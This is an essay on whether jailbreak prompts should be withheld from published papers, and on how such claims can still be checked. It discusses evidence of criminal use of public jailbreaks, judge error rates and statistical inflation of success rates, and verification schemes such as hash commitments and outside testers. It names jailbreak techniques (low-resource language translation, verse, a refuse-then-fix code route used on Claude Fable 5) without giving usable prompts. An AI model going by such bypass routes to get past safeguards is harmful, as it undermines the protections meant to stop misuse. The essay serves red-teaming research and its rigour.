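Whether withholding the prompts prevents misuse depends on how many misusers could rebuild them, and there is very little direct evidence about that. Barton-Cooper's afternoon of work and Pliny's independent discovery of something similar show that skilled people can find such methods. But successes attract more notice than failed attempts, so these two cases don't show how many people tried and gave up.

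*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five attacks rebuilt from their published papers alone. These versions succeeded 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 77.0% in the original reports and 86.3% when the original code was available too. Withholding only the code therefore tends to weaken an attack without disabling it, although the loss varied widely between the five. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of withholding the prompts too, because the papers in the study described their methods for readers who wanted to repeat them.

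Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks, most of them with the help of the original code, and sorted them into a few families. This suggests that researchers keep returning to the same ideas, which would make a withheld technique easier to rediscover. But the attacks may be similar because researchers borrow from each other's papers.

On cybercrime forums, however, Hughes and colleagues found many people asking for jailbreaks and complaining that working ones had become hard to find. Ordinary criminals would have less reason to ask if they could easily make their own. Rebuilding a withheld prompt may therefore be easy for a specialist but a real obstacle for most of the people an author is worried about.

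A direct test would give one group a redacted paper and another only the earlier literature, then measure how long each took to produce a working prompt. None of these studies ran such a test, so an author's estimate of how well a redaction works is mostly a guess about other people's skill and patience.

### What misusers have done with public jailbreaks

Some misusers do try published jailbreak prompts. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) examined how government-backed hacking groups had used the company's Gemini assistant. In a handful of cases, the hackers pasted in publicly available jailbreak prompts and added a short request, such as basic instructions to write malware. Gemini refused. One group tried two public prompts and then abandoned the session. Google's analysts saw no original or persistent attempts to design better prompts.

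Government-backed hackers copied prompts from the internet, even though one would most expect them to write their own. The finding supports the view that people will use a ready template. It also suggests that public templates may be of little use to attackers, because the developer can read them too. But Google was reporting on its own product, and only on users whom its analysts had linked to known groups, so its figures would not include a hacker who got past both the safeguards and the analysts.

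The report is also old for this field. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes attackers shifting towards the "industrial-scale application" of generative models. The Indian Express reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. These developments show that attackers now use AI much more, but not that they depend on published jailbreaks to do it.

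Hughes and colleagues have the best evidence on ordinary criminals. They searched a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and messages for discussions of AI, analysed the results by computer, and read thousands of them. Early jailbreaks of the mainstream chatbots had some success. From late 2024, forum users grew frustrated because new methods usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many turned to well-established jailbreaks for offline models, which were reliable because the models were "frozen in time". In the first half of 2026, people were still looking for jailbreaks, and the ones they shared had become more elaborate.

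Very few of these people seem to have benefited much. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used jailbroken models to learn hacking or build working tools. The models discussed illegal subjects, but mostly in general terms. People who could already program got useful help from AI, usually with routine code that didn't require a jailbreak. The apparent makers of one criminal chatbot conceded that anyone with a well-known jailbreak could get the same results from ChatGPT.

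Evidence from the forums is incomplete, because organised criminals and government hackers mostly work elsewhere, and anyone with a profitable method has a reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers on these forums love to advertise, so real gains would have left more traces. That seems right for products and services, but less so for a person who needs one good answer and has nothing to sell.

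Mai and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute reached a compatible result by testing models directly. They found that models gave little practical help with fraud and cybercrime unless the user went to great lengths to get round the safeguards. This is reassuring about the average criminal, but it is also an argument for withholding a good template, which would save users that effort.

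A single skilled person can undo the effect of a redaction by selling the output. In 2023 a user on the forums was selling fake nude images of women, made with an AI system, for a dollar each, with discounts for larger orders. The buyers didn't need a jailbreak or any knowledge of AI. For harms like this, the number of people who can reconstruct a method matters less than whether any of them will sell what it produces. Hughes and colleagues still see a benefit in making the images harder to produce, because far more people can make them when a popular model does so on request. They suggest tracking the sellers' prices over time as a rough measure of how well some safeguards work.

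The short life of public jailbreaks is also an argument for release. *Do Anything Now* describes one group of prompts that took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because their users had asked each other to keep them off public sites to avoid detection. Those users evidently believed that publicity would get the prompts blocked. If they were right, publishing a jailbreak may shorten the time it works for people who already have it. A private report to the developer could do the same without revealing the jailbreak to anyone else, but only if the developer acts on it, and Barton-Cooper found that some developers kept releasing models with the weakness he had reported.

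Nearly all of this evidence comes from fraud and computer crime, where many people attempt misuse and researchers can watch them. It is a poor guide to biological or chemical weapons, where a few days of access might be enough and one success could outweigh thousands of failures. The Indian Express reports that chatbots have told biosecurity experts how to release deadly pathogens, although an expert is much better than a novice at asking the right questions and spotting a wrong answer. An author writing about these weapons has to decide whether to withhold the prompts with almost no record of real misuse, and the absence of known cases is weak evidence that a published template would be safe.

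## What can readers not check when the prompts are missing?

An author who withholds a prompt to prevent misuse also deprives honest readers of evidence. How much evidence they lose depends on what the author claims. A statement like "this prompt works" usually combines several claims, and the author can support some of them quite well without printing the prompt.

### The parts of a claim

Suppose a preprint reports that a new prompt gets leading models to comply with 60% of harmful requests. Its author claims that the effect exists, is about this large, holds across models, has the cause given in the paper, and is new.

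| Part of the claim | What a redacted paper can still offer | What readers can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The effect exists | A full answer with the dangerous details cut, or a specialist's opinion of it | Whether that prompt produced that answer |
| It has the stated size | Numbers of trials and successes, grading rules, the grader's error rates | Whether the grader was right about these answers, and whether more trials would give the same rate |
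| It holds across models | Results for each model, with versions and settings | Whether it works on any model the author didn't test |
| It comes from the stated cause | Results for plain requests, and for the prompt with parts removed | Whether something else in the prompt explains the effect |
| It is new | Names of related techniques and a dated preprint | Whether the prompt closely resembles a public one |

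The easiest claim to support is that an effect exists, because one real success is enough. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) accept that testers can use jailbreaks as an "existence proof" without trying to measure anything. They criticize people who turn the results into success rates and compare them.

The cause is much harder to establish. Barton-Cooper's tests show that one numbered component of his template mattered a great deal, but readers don't know what that component is, so they can't propose and test a different explanation for its effect.

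It is almost impossible for readers to judge whether a technique is new without the text of its prompts. They can learn from a dated preprint when the author made a claim, but not what the hidden prompt contained on that date. Owiredu-Ashley avoids this problem in *ADVERSA* by not claiming a new vulnerability.

### How far chance can move a result

Owiredu-Ashley reports four jailbreaks in 15 conversations, or 26.7%. With so few conversations, luck could have moved the figure a long way in either direction. Statisticians often express this uncertainty with a 95% Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

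(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For four successes in 15, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 52%. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The result is therefore compatible with an attacking model that succeeds one time in nine and with one that succeeds half the time.

The figures for single models are even less precise. The technique succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five conversations (an interval of about 12% to 77%), and against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one of five each (about 4% to 62%). These ranges are only rough, because the formula assumes independent trials with the same chance of success, and Owiredu-Ashley tried five different objectives once each on every model.

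He warns in *ADVERSA* that its percentages have no confidence interval and that readers should not treat any finding as a stable property of a model. He also reports that all three of the attacking model's refusals came in conversations with Gemini, which therefore faced fewer attacks and may look safer than it is. He had planned 6,000 conversations but couldn't afford them. At the same success rate, that many independent trials would have narrowed the confidence interval to about 26–28%.

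Readers can estimate the sampling error without the prompts by calculating a confidence interval from the number of trials and successes. They need the prompts to run more trials and narrow that interval.

### Counting attempts and choosing requests

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the author allowed for each request. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts works is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues use the number 392 because Huang and colleagues had picked the best of 392 answers to each request for their own method, but generated only one answer per request for a rival method. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for the rival.

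Repeated attempts can make a jailbreak look much more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent an older open model 160 plain requests from an earlier study, 50 times each, without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as a success. The earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, also with about 50 attempts per request. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't a precise measure of the jailbreak's effect, but most of the apparent effect could have come from asking repeatedly. An author who withholds a prompt can still rule this out by reporting the number of attempts and testing the plain requests the same number of times.

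Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought there was only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They could discover this because the earlier team had published its requests. If an author withholds the requests along with the prompt, readers can't tell whether the prompt got past the model's safeguards or the model just answered a reasonable question.

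Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success ambiguously and that the accompanying code often leaves out how it was calculated. Nobody can correct such problems afterwards unless the team kept very detailed logs.

### Errors in grading

Few researchers have time to read thousands of answers. Most use an automated judge, a language model that grades whether another model's answer was harmful and compliant. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes it recognises, and its false-positive rate is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. On average, a study will report:

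observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a jailbreak actually works 5% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The judge correctly counts 4.75% of all answers as successes and wrongly counts another 9.5%, a tenth of the 95% that failed. The paper would report a success rate of about 14%, nearly three times the true rate, and two-thirds of its reported successes would be false. This happens even with a fairly accurate judge because failures are so much more common than successes.

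A reader who sees a 14% success rate can't tell whether the jailbreak worked that often or the judge inflated a much lower rate. Chance can also inflate the result in a small study. With the same true rate and the same judge, a study of 15 conversations would record four or more successes about 15% of the time. A reader with the transcripts could check whether the recorded successes were real. Without them, the reader can't distinguish a strong jailbreak from a weak one that had a generous judge or a lucky run.

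If an author reports the judge's error rates, readers can calculate the true rate by subtracting the false-positive rate from the observed rate, then dividing by the difference between the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. In the example, 4.25 divided by 85 gives the true rate of 5%. This correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the paper's answers as it did in testing.

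A judge's errors often affect some models' scores more than others. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that are equally easy to jailbreak, each with a true success rate of 50%. A judge grades 80% of each model's answers correctly but makes a different mix of errors on each, so on average it reports 60% for one model and 46% for the other. They also cite a real case in which judges repeatedly mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for compliance, an error that was rare with other models. The ranking in a redacted table may therefore partly reflect how accurately the judge graded each model.

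### What happens when people check the judges

Maple and colleagues compared their own judges for the MLCommons benchmark with human labels on 859 answers. In October 2026 they reported that the judges marked 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe and 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe. They had tuned the system to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, which tends to produce more false alarms.

The judge's 37.9% error rate on safe answers can't apply to the whole benchmark. If the judge had flagged that share of all safe answers and an even larger share of unsafe ones, the benchmark's overall rate under attack would have been above 37.9%, but it was 18.65%. The labelled answers must have been harder to grade than the rest. Maple and colleagues warn against treating their absolute rates as precise, and a reader can't correct those rates by putting the published error rates into the formula.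 The human labels are imperfect too. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and mostly agreed on the final verdict, but only one person labelled each of the others.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that open models gave under attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the automated judges did only slightly better than guessing. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false positives. However, people labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the results cover doubtful answers and make the judges look worse than they would on a full set.

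The same study found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong by human standards. In *ADVERSA*, a panel of three models graded every answer, and all three agreed on each of the four jailbreaks. Their agreement makes a careless grading error less likely, but they could all have made the same mistake. The three judges were also the models that Owiredu-Ashley was testing.

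Automated judges can also undercount successful jailbreaks. For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers labelled 600 jailbreak attempts by hand and found that the automated grading had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures but had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. The testers weren't specialists in the subjects involved, so their labels may contain errors. If the labels were roughly right, a paper using this judge would usually understate how well a strong jailbreak worked, which is more dangerous than overstating it for anyone deciding whether to release a model.

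A grader's false positives and missed successes can also cancel out, leaving a plausible total. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six graders on the same human-labelled answers. In one set of 330 answers, people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. Mu's percentages imply that the grader from JailbreakBench flagged 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Using it would have given a success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%, even though more than a third of the answers it flagged were not successes. The best grader, JADES, wrongly flagged about 4% of the failures in that set.

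Mu, an independent researcher, could do this work only because earlier teams had released their models' answers along with the human labels. If those teams had published only success rates, nobody outside them could have found the wrong verdicts.

### Claims that shrank under inspection

An author who prints only the opening of a model's answer, even for good safety reasons, may leave out the part that shows the jailbreak failed. *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a paper that reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into a little-used language. That paper included the beginning of an answer that appeared to give instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the test and read the full answers, they found mostly vague or incoherent text, with nothing useful about explosives.

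They then tested the automated graders against human scores. They applied 17 jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests and collected answers from four models, one of which had no safety training. Five people scored each answer for how far it met the harmful request, until the $2,500 budget ran out, producing 1,361 labelled answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, five of the seven existing automated methods gave scores that were too high on average. The worst, which checked whether the answer contained a phrase typical of a refusal, overestimated by 0.48. On one model, it tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order to the human ranking.

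Souly and colleagues built their own judge, StrongREJECT, which gives refusals zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are. On average, its scores were neither much too high nor much too low. They used it to score 37 jailbreaks on 313 harmful requests. Only two averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o, and most did much worse than their inventors had claimed. Part of that gap comes from the scale, because a half-useful answer scores about 0.5 with StrongREJECT but may count as a complete success elsewhere. Still, StrongREJECT ranked second of six graders on both sets of answers in a comparison by Mu, who had no part in building it.

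An attacker who could choose the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have got a nearly perfect score almost every time, so the study doesn't show that the models were safe. A few methods worked very well, but the inflated claims made them hard to tell apart from the rest.

Authors can overstate a jailbreak's success without meaning to. Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that were best at stopping refusals also tended to make the models less capable. A model would agree to help and then give a poor answer, which a judge checking only for refusals would count as a success. An author could believe the resulting success rate and withhold the prompt because the rate looked alarming.

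The problem persists with models newer than those in the 2024 study. Maple and colleagues had the original papers to work from, but still could not reproduce some published success rates in 2026. They point to differing definitions of success, newer models, and attacks tuned to one model that didn't work on others. When a paper leaves out the prompt, an attempt to reproduce its results may also fail because the reader rebuilt the method wrongly. The author can always give that explanation, and readers can't refute it without the prompt.

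### When the prompt is supposed to do something else

If a paper claims that its prompting technique improves reasoning, withholding the prompt also withholds the evidence for that claim, and the claim could be false for several ordinary reasons.

Without the prompt, readers cannot easily tell from a table of results whether it included worked examples that closely resemble the test questions. They also cannot easily tell whether it just made the model write longer answers, which any request for more detail would also do. Both would be easy to spot in the prompt's text.

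The author may also have tried many wordings and reported only the best. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly whatever the wording, and an author tries 50 wordings, each on a new set of 100 questions. The best will typically score around 80% by luck alone. If the winning prompt is published, readers can run it on new questions and find that it scores about 70%. They can't do this if the author withholds the prompt as too dangerous, so the false advantage stays in the literature.

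When a paper withholds a prompt because it might be dangerous, readers can't run the test most likely to expose a weak result. The claim of danger may also make the result look stronger, since readers tend to assume that a dangerous prompt must be powerful. But an author can suspect a danger without having shown that it exists, and a prompt that does weaken safeguards may not improve anything else.

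Souly and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt an author who claims that one prompt both weakens safeguards and improves reasoning. They applied the same 37 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o. The jailbreaks that reduced refusals most tended to lower its scores. This evidence is weak because people designed those jailbreaks to defeat safeguards, not to improve the model's answers, and because GPT-4o is an old model.

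An author can support the claim that a prompt is dangerous without printing it, by reporting compliance rates with and without it. Readers could then judge the claim as they would any other redacted result, with the same doubts about sampling and grading. If the prompt made no difference, the author would lose the main reason for withholding it.

### Withholding in good faith

An author who withholds a prompt is not necessarily bluffing. Authors could cite safety whether or not they had found a real weakness, and it would be unfair to assume that they had found nothing. If readers treated every omission as an admission of failure, they would also pressure careful authors to publish material that could hurt people.

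Readers can look at how an author treats the rest of the evidence. Maple and colleagues and Owiredu-Ashley all withheld their prompts, but Maple and colleagues published error rates that make their own benchmark look worse, and Owiredu-Ashley listed the ways his experiment could mislead. People who wanted to hide a weak result would have had little reason to do either. Readers have less reason to trust a paper that describes a danger vaguely, gives a single impressive percentage and reports no failed trials.

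An author acting in good faith can still get a wrong result from a bad judge or a lucky sample, and is less likely to discover the error if nobody else can run the prompt. Readers can believe that the author is honest without accepting the result. They can also take precautions against an unconfirmed danger if those precautions take little effort.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 an export-control directive led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, although the directive was aimed at foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Willison, who had set up a script to query Fable 5 every minute, lost access that evening, less than five hours after the directive reached Anthropic.

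In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government how to bypass the model's safeguards, but said it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws.

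But the same statement says Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and a report on one potential jailbreak. The company concluded that the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and customers who had lost access to the model couldn't check it.

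Anthropic later gave a copy of the White House's report to Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her. By her account, the researchers had used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris concluded that the model was "working as intended" for people who defend computer systems.

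Her account separates two claims that were both implied by the word "jailbreak". The effect existed, at least in the sense that the model refused one request and accepted a closely related one. But according to Anthropic, it did not make Fable 5 unusually dangerous, because other models could do the same work. Outsiders could not have made that distinction from the announcement alone.

Moussouris's description is far more useful than an unexplained claim of danger because other specialists can dispute its details, although she is only one expert and received the report from the company that wanted to restore its model. Someone could argue, for example, that scripts for testing a repair also help an attacker break into systems whose owners haven't installed it. Moussouris says that defenders need those scripts to confirm that a repair works, and that a developer couldn't remove the model's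 ability to write them without making it worse at fixing bugs.

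## How can others test a method that is not public?

Moussouris could assess the claim about Fable 5 because Anthropic gave her the report behind it. Most readers of a redacted paper don't get that kind of access, but the author can still let a few people test the method, or publish enough for everyone to check part of the claim. The table compares six arrangements, and an author can combine several of them.

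| Arrangement | Who sees the prompt | What it can establish | What an independent researcher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Vetted reviewers | Whether the records support the published results | Good records and a willing reviewer |
| Materials on request | Anyone the author approves | Whatever the recipient decides to test | Time, and some way to vet strangers |
| Cryptographic commitment | Nobody, until the author reveals it | That the text existed by a certain date and hasn't changed | A free program |
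| Outside tester | The tester, and the developer of any hosted model | Whether the prompt works on requests the author didn't choose | Someone with the money and permission to run the test |
| Harmless tests | Nobody | Whether the prompt changes how models treat harmless requests | Harmless requests that models refuse |
| Release of everything else | Nobody | Whether the requests, grading and arithmetic are sound | Careful record-keeping |

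### Controlled access for vetted reviewers

Maple and colleagues recommend that researchers keep the complete record of a study for controlled access, including the attack materials, test settings, timestamps, system identifiers, answers and scores. They suggest writing a confidential appendix, keeping the evidence in a secure repository, asking a third party to verify the results, or submitting a timestamped copy. They expect such measures to help settle disputes and preserve the researcher's credit.

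A reviewer with the record can recount the successes, read and regrade the answers, and find mistakes that outsiders can't. After running the tests for their benchmark, Maple and colleagues discovered that one of the eight systems tested, a small Qwen model, had also written the prompts for one of the attacks. They had also used it to choose the settings for the attacks. They kept the result and warned that it might make the model look more vulnerable than it is. The list of attacks is secret, so readers know about this only because the team reported it.

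Maple and colleagues describe one review by October 2026, in which a member organisation of MLCommons examined how the team had implemented the attacks. They don't name the organisation or say what it found. This is better than no review, but a member of MLCommons is not fully independent of it, and checking the implementations wouldn't show whether the judges had graded the answers correctly. Authorised auditors and researchers can access the rest of the evidence, so they could still carry out a fuller review.

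Even a thorough reviewer may miss runs that an author left out of the record. The reviewer has to run the prompt again to rule that out. Readers also have to trust the reviewer, which is easier if the reviewer signs a statement of what they checked and what they didn't.

One person can easily keep good records, but finding a qualified reviewer is harder. MLCommons does not exclude people who work alone. Two of its benchmark's authors list themselves as independent, and some of the benchmark's attacks came from community submissions. However, submitting a prompt to MLCommons would not verify a preprint about that prompt, because MLCommons neither names the attacks it uses nor publishes a score for each one.

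### Materials on request

Many authors offer to send the missing material to anyone with a good reason to ask. The requester explains who they are and what they want to do, and the author decides whether to share it. This is potentially the most informative arrangement because a successful requester can repeat the study exactly, but the offer alone is not evidence that the method works.

The weakness is that authors choose who may check their work. If an author turns down a sceptic, outsiders can't tell whether the author was worried about misuse or about what the sceptic might find. Barton-Cooper's fixed rule excludes many people, but they know in advance that they won't qualify.

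This problem is common outside AI. An analysis of about 12,000 medical studies, published by the Peer Review Congress, found that most had plans to share data only at the lead investigator's discretion, with no timeframe.

Authors also break these promises very often. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) examined 3,556 articles that BioMed Central published in January 2019. In 1,792 of them, the authors had stated that they were willing to share their data. When the researchers wrote to all of these authors to request it, only 254 replied, and only 6.8% of the 1,792 provided the data. That was no better than the usual rate for authors who had promised nothing. A smaller study, *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, found five trials whose authors offered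 data on request. Its researchers followed each trial's stated procedure but could not reach any of them.

These figures come from medicine, where authors may have to protect patients' privacy and prepare large files. A prompt is much easier to send, but an author who withheld it for safety can refuse requests for the same reason, and an independent researcher who loses interest has no institution to answer emails for them. The rate for prompts could therefore be higher or lower than 7%, and readers shouldn't count on a reply.

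An author can make an offer to share the method on request more credible by publishing the criteria for access, setting a deadline for answering, and reporting how many requests they refused. One person can do all of this, but vetting requesters is harder because a stranger can easily invent a research purpose, and the author can't control what the recipient does with the text.

### A cryptographic commitment

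An author can keep a prompt secret and still prove later that they had it, by using a hash function. This is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash.

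The author commits to a prompt as follows:

1. Save the exact prompt, p, in a file.
2. Generate a random secret, r, of a fixed length such as 32 bytes.
3. Join the two and compute c = SHA-256(r ‖ p), where ‖ means "followed by".
4. Print c in the preprint, and keep r and p safe.
5. Later, reveal r and p, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with c.

The secret stops people from guessing the prompt. If the author had hashed the prompt alone, anyone with a rough idea of its wording could hash millions of candidates a second until one matched. This would probably fail for a long prompt but might work for a single sentence. With the secret included, a person would also have to guess 32 random bytes, which have 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The author should fix and state the secret's length in advance, because otherwise they could later claim that some of the secret belonged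 to the prompt.

When the author reveals both parts, readers can confirm that this exact text existed when the preprint appeared, but not that it works, that the author wrote it, or that it produced the results in the paper. An author could also commit to 100 prompts and later reveal only the one that looked best, so readers should ask how many commitments there were.

A commitment is more useful when combined with other arrangements. The author can reveal r and p privately to a reviewer, who can then confirm that they are testing the prompt from the paper and not an improved version. The author can also commit to the full set of answers and scores, so that they can't quietly change the evidence after someone criticises it. This is free and takes a few minutes, so it suits an independent researcher better than any other arrangement. The main danger is losing the secret or saving the file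 again with slightly different spacing, because then the hashes won't match.

### Proving that a secret method works

Cryptographers have a stronger tool, the zero-knowledge proof. It lets someone prove that a secret input makes a public program produce a certain result, without revealing the input. Google used one in March 2026 when it reported that future quantum computers could break widely used encryption with fewer resources than experts had thought. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explain that the company withheld its circuits, the sequences of operations a quantum computer would carry out, and published a proof about them instead. The public program simulated a secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, stopped if the circuit gave a wrong answer, and counted the resources the circuit used.

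About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how bugs in Google's program let Trail of Bits' engineers hide the resources their circuit needed. The program counted none of the most resource-intensive operations, although the circuit used nearly six million of them, and the forged proof passed Google's original check. Google has since repaired the program, and Trail of Bits says Google's scientific claims are unaffected. The engineers printed a SHA-256 hash of their circuit next to the forged proof, which illustrates that a hash is little evidence that a claim is true.

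A similar proof for a jailbreak would have to cover every calculation the language model made while answering, and then the grading. If the model's weights are private, only the developer could produce one. For an open-weight model, the proof would require a very large amount of computation, since proving each step is computationally demanding even for much smaller programs. The proof would also show only that the judge counted the answers as successes, even if it was wrong to do so because the answers were vague.

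### An outside tester who chooses the requests

For most readers, the best substitute for seeing the prompt is a score from someone with no stake in the result. The author sends the prompt privately to a tester, who picks requests the author has never seen. The tester runs each request with and without the prompt, with the same number of attempts each way, then grades the answers and publishes only the scores. If the author has published a commitment, the tester first checks that the prompt matches it.

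Such a test shows whether the effect exists, and roughly how large it is, on requests the author couldn't choose to make the method look better. It doesn't show why the prompt works. Readers also have to trust the tester's grading, so the tester should publish the judge's error rates and have people read some of the answers.

A small test can expose a badly inflated claim if the claimed success rate is high. Suppose an author says that a prompt works 60% of the time, and a tester tries it on 20 requests. If the claim is true, the chance of five or fewer successes is only about 0.2%. If the prompt really works 10% of the time, that chance is about 99%. These figures assume that the trials are independent and the grading is correct. Measuring the rate precisely takes many more trials. Even with 120 successes in 200 trials, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 53% to 67%.

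The same arrangement works for a prompt that supposedly improves reasoning. The tester writes new questions, or takes them from a private set, and compares the prompt with an ordinary instruction of similar length. An advantage that came from trying 50 wordings and keeping the one that happened to score best would mostly disappear on these questions. This test involves no harmful requests, so an author could more easily find someone to run it.

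A tester who uses a hosted model sends the prompt to the company that runs it. That may not matter if the author has already told the company, but it does if the author wants only the tester to see the text. Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models, partly to control who retained their prompts and partly because the terms of hosted services may forbid adversarial testing. An independent researcher needs a tester who has permission or who works on models that don't require it. Running 20 requests is a much smaller favour to ask of a fellow researcher than a full audit, and the results might be nearly as useful.

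### Harmless requests and sanitised examples

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. A cautious model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen program. An author can collect such requests, run them with and without the secret prompt, and report how many refusals disappear. Because the answers are harmless, the author can print them in full, and readers can grade them without relying on a judge. One person can run this test cheaply and without asking a model for anything dangerous.

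A prompt could remove every mistaken refusal in this test and still fail on dangerous requests. A model that refuses a harmless request because of one alarming word may need only a little context to change its answer. But its developer has probably trained it much harder to refuse real requests about weapons, and may have added a filter that reacts to the subject.

Maple and colleagues note that some developers may train a model to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse it even when the request inside is harmless. This is one possible explanation for why three of their eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain harmful requests. A test that uses harmless requests can detect this kind of defence, but not a filter that responds only to dangerous subjects.

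Sanitised examples are even less useful for testing a method. The baking poem that Bisconti and colleagues printed shows readers roughly what their poems look like. But models have no reason to refuse a cake recipe, so getting one shows only that the model interpreted the poem correctly. If an author instead removes the parts of a prompt that make it work, the remainder will fail whether or not the original worked.

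### Everything except the prompt

An author who withholds only the prompt can publish the test requests, grading code, instructions to graders, settings, model versions, dates and a score for every item. Many of the requests may already be public in standard benchmarks. With these materials, readers can check that the requests were harmful, repeat the arithmetic, and run the grading code on answers that people have already labelled to see how often it makes mistakes. They still have to trust that the secret prompt produced the scores.

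Readers can learn much more from a score for each request than from an average. Suppose compliance rises from 10 requests in 100 to 40 when the author adds the prompt. The average is the same whether the 30 extra successes are spread across every subject or all concern copyright. It also doesn't show whether the prompt made the model refuse some requests that it had previously answered. An author may have good reason to withhold the individual scores for the most dangerous subjects, but can usually release the rest.

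Bisconti and colleagues made some outside checks possible. They used three open-weight models as judges so that others could audit the grading, published the rule for combining the verdicts, and collected 2,100 human labels on 600 answers. The list of models also shows that all three judges were among the 25 systems under test, so each judge helped to grade its own answers.

Even someone who has the full prompt may not be able to reproduce a result, because the model may have changed. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found at least one of nine common methodological problems in every paper. One of these problems is that a single model name can refer to several versions. In the study's own tests, how well a model resisted jailbreaks depended on its version and on quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely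 to save memory. The study recommends reporting the exact version or the date of access, and the level of quantization for open models.

Publishing everything doesn't guarantee that others can repeat a test. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a study of models as reviewers of scientific papers, comes with its code, prompts and model outputs, but warns that commercial services change over time and that results may vary slightly between runs even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Models can also become unavailable. Maple and colleagues selected ten systems but lost two before they could finish testing, because the company hosting them changed what it offered. For some time after 12 June 2026, nobody outside Anthropic could have repeated a test on Claude Fable 5.

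An author can reduce the problem by including an open-weight model in the test and recording exactly which file they used. Anyone who later gets access to the prompt can then repeat the test fairly on at least one model. Running each prompt several times also helps. Bisconti and colleagues ran each prompt once on each model, so if the same poem later fails, the cause could be either chance or an updated model.

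### Repeating a study with new prompts

If a paper describes its method well enough, readers can make their own version and test whether it has the same effect, without needing the original material. This worked for Google's quantum circuits. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that outsiders matched and then improved on them within two months. Craig Gidney, who helped write Google's paper, says on his blog that the team "didn't expect the proofs to survive the year". People can check a new circuit by simulating it, so the outsiders could confirm that such efficient circuits exist without seeing Google's.

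Jailbreaks are harder to confirm in this way because success depends on the models, the requests and the grading. Suppose another team wrote 20 new poems and tested them on the same models with the same judges. If the poems worked, that would support the general claim that verse weakens safeguards, but it would not confirm the 62% success rate, which was measured on the original 20 poems. If they failed, the original finding might be wrong, the new poems might be worse, or the developers might have fixed the weakness. The team could narrow down the cause by rerunning the prose versions of the requests and including models that haven't changed.

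The poetry preprint prompted a follow-up in December 2025, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025). Queiroz criticises the original study and proposes a way to test the idea in Portuguese, with control over metre, rhythm and stress. He reports no tests of his own, so his paper is not a replication and can't show whether the poems work in Portuguese or any other language.

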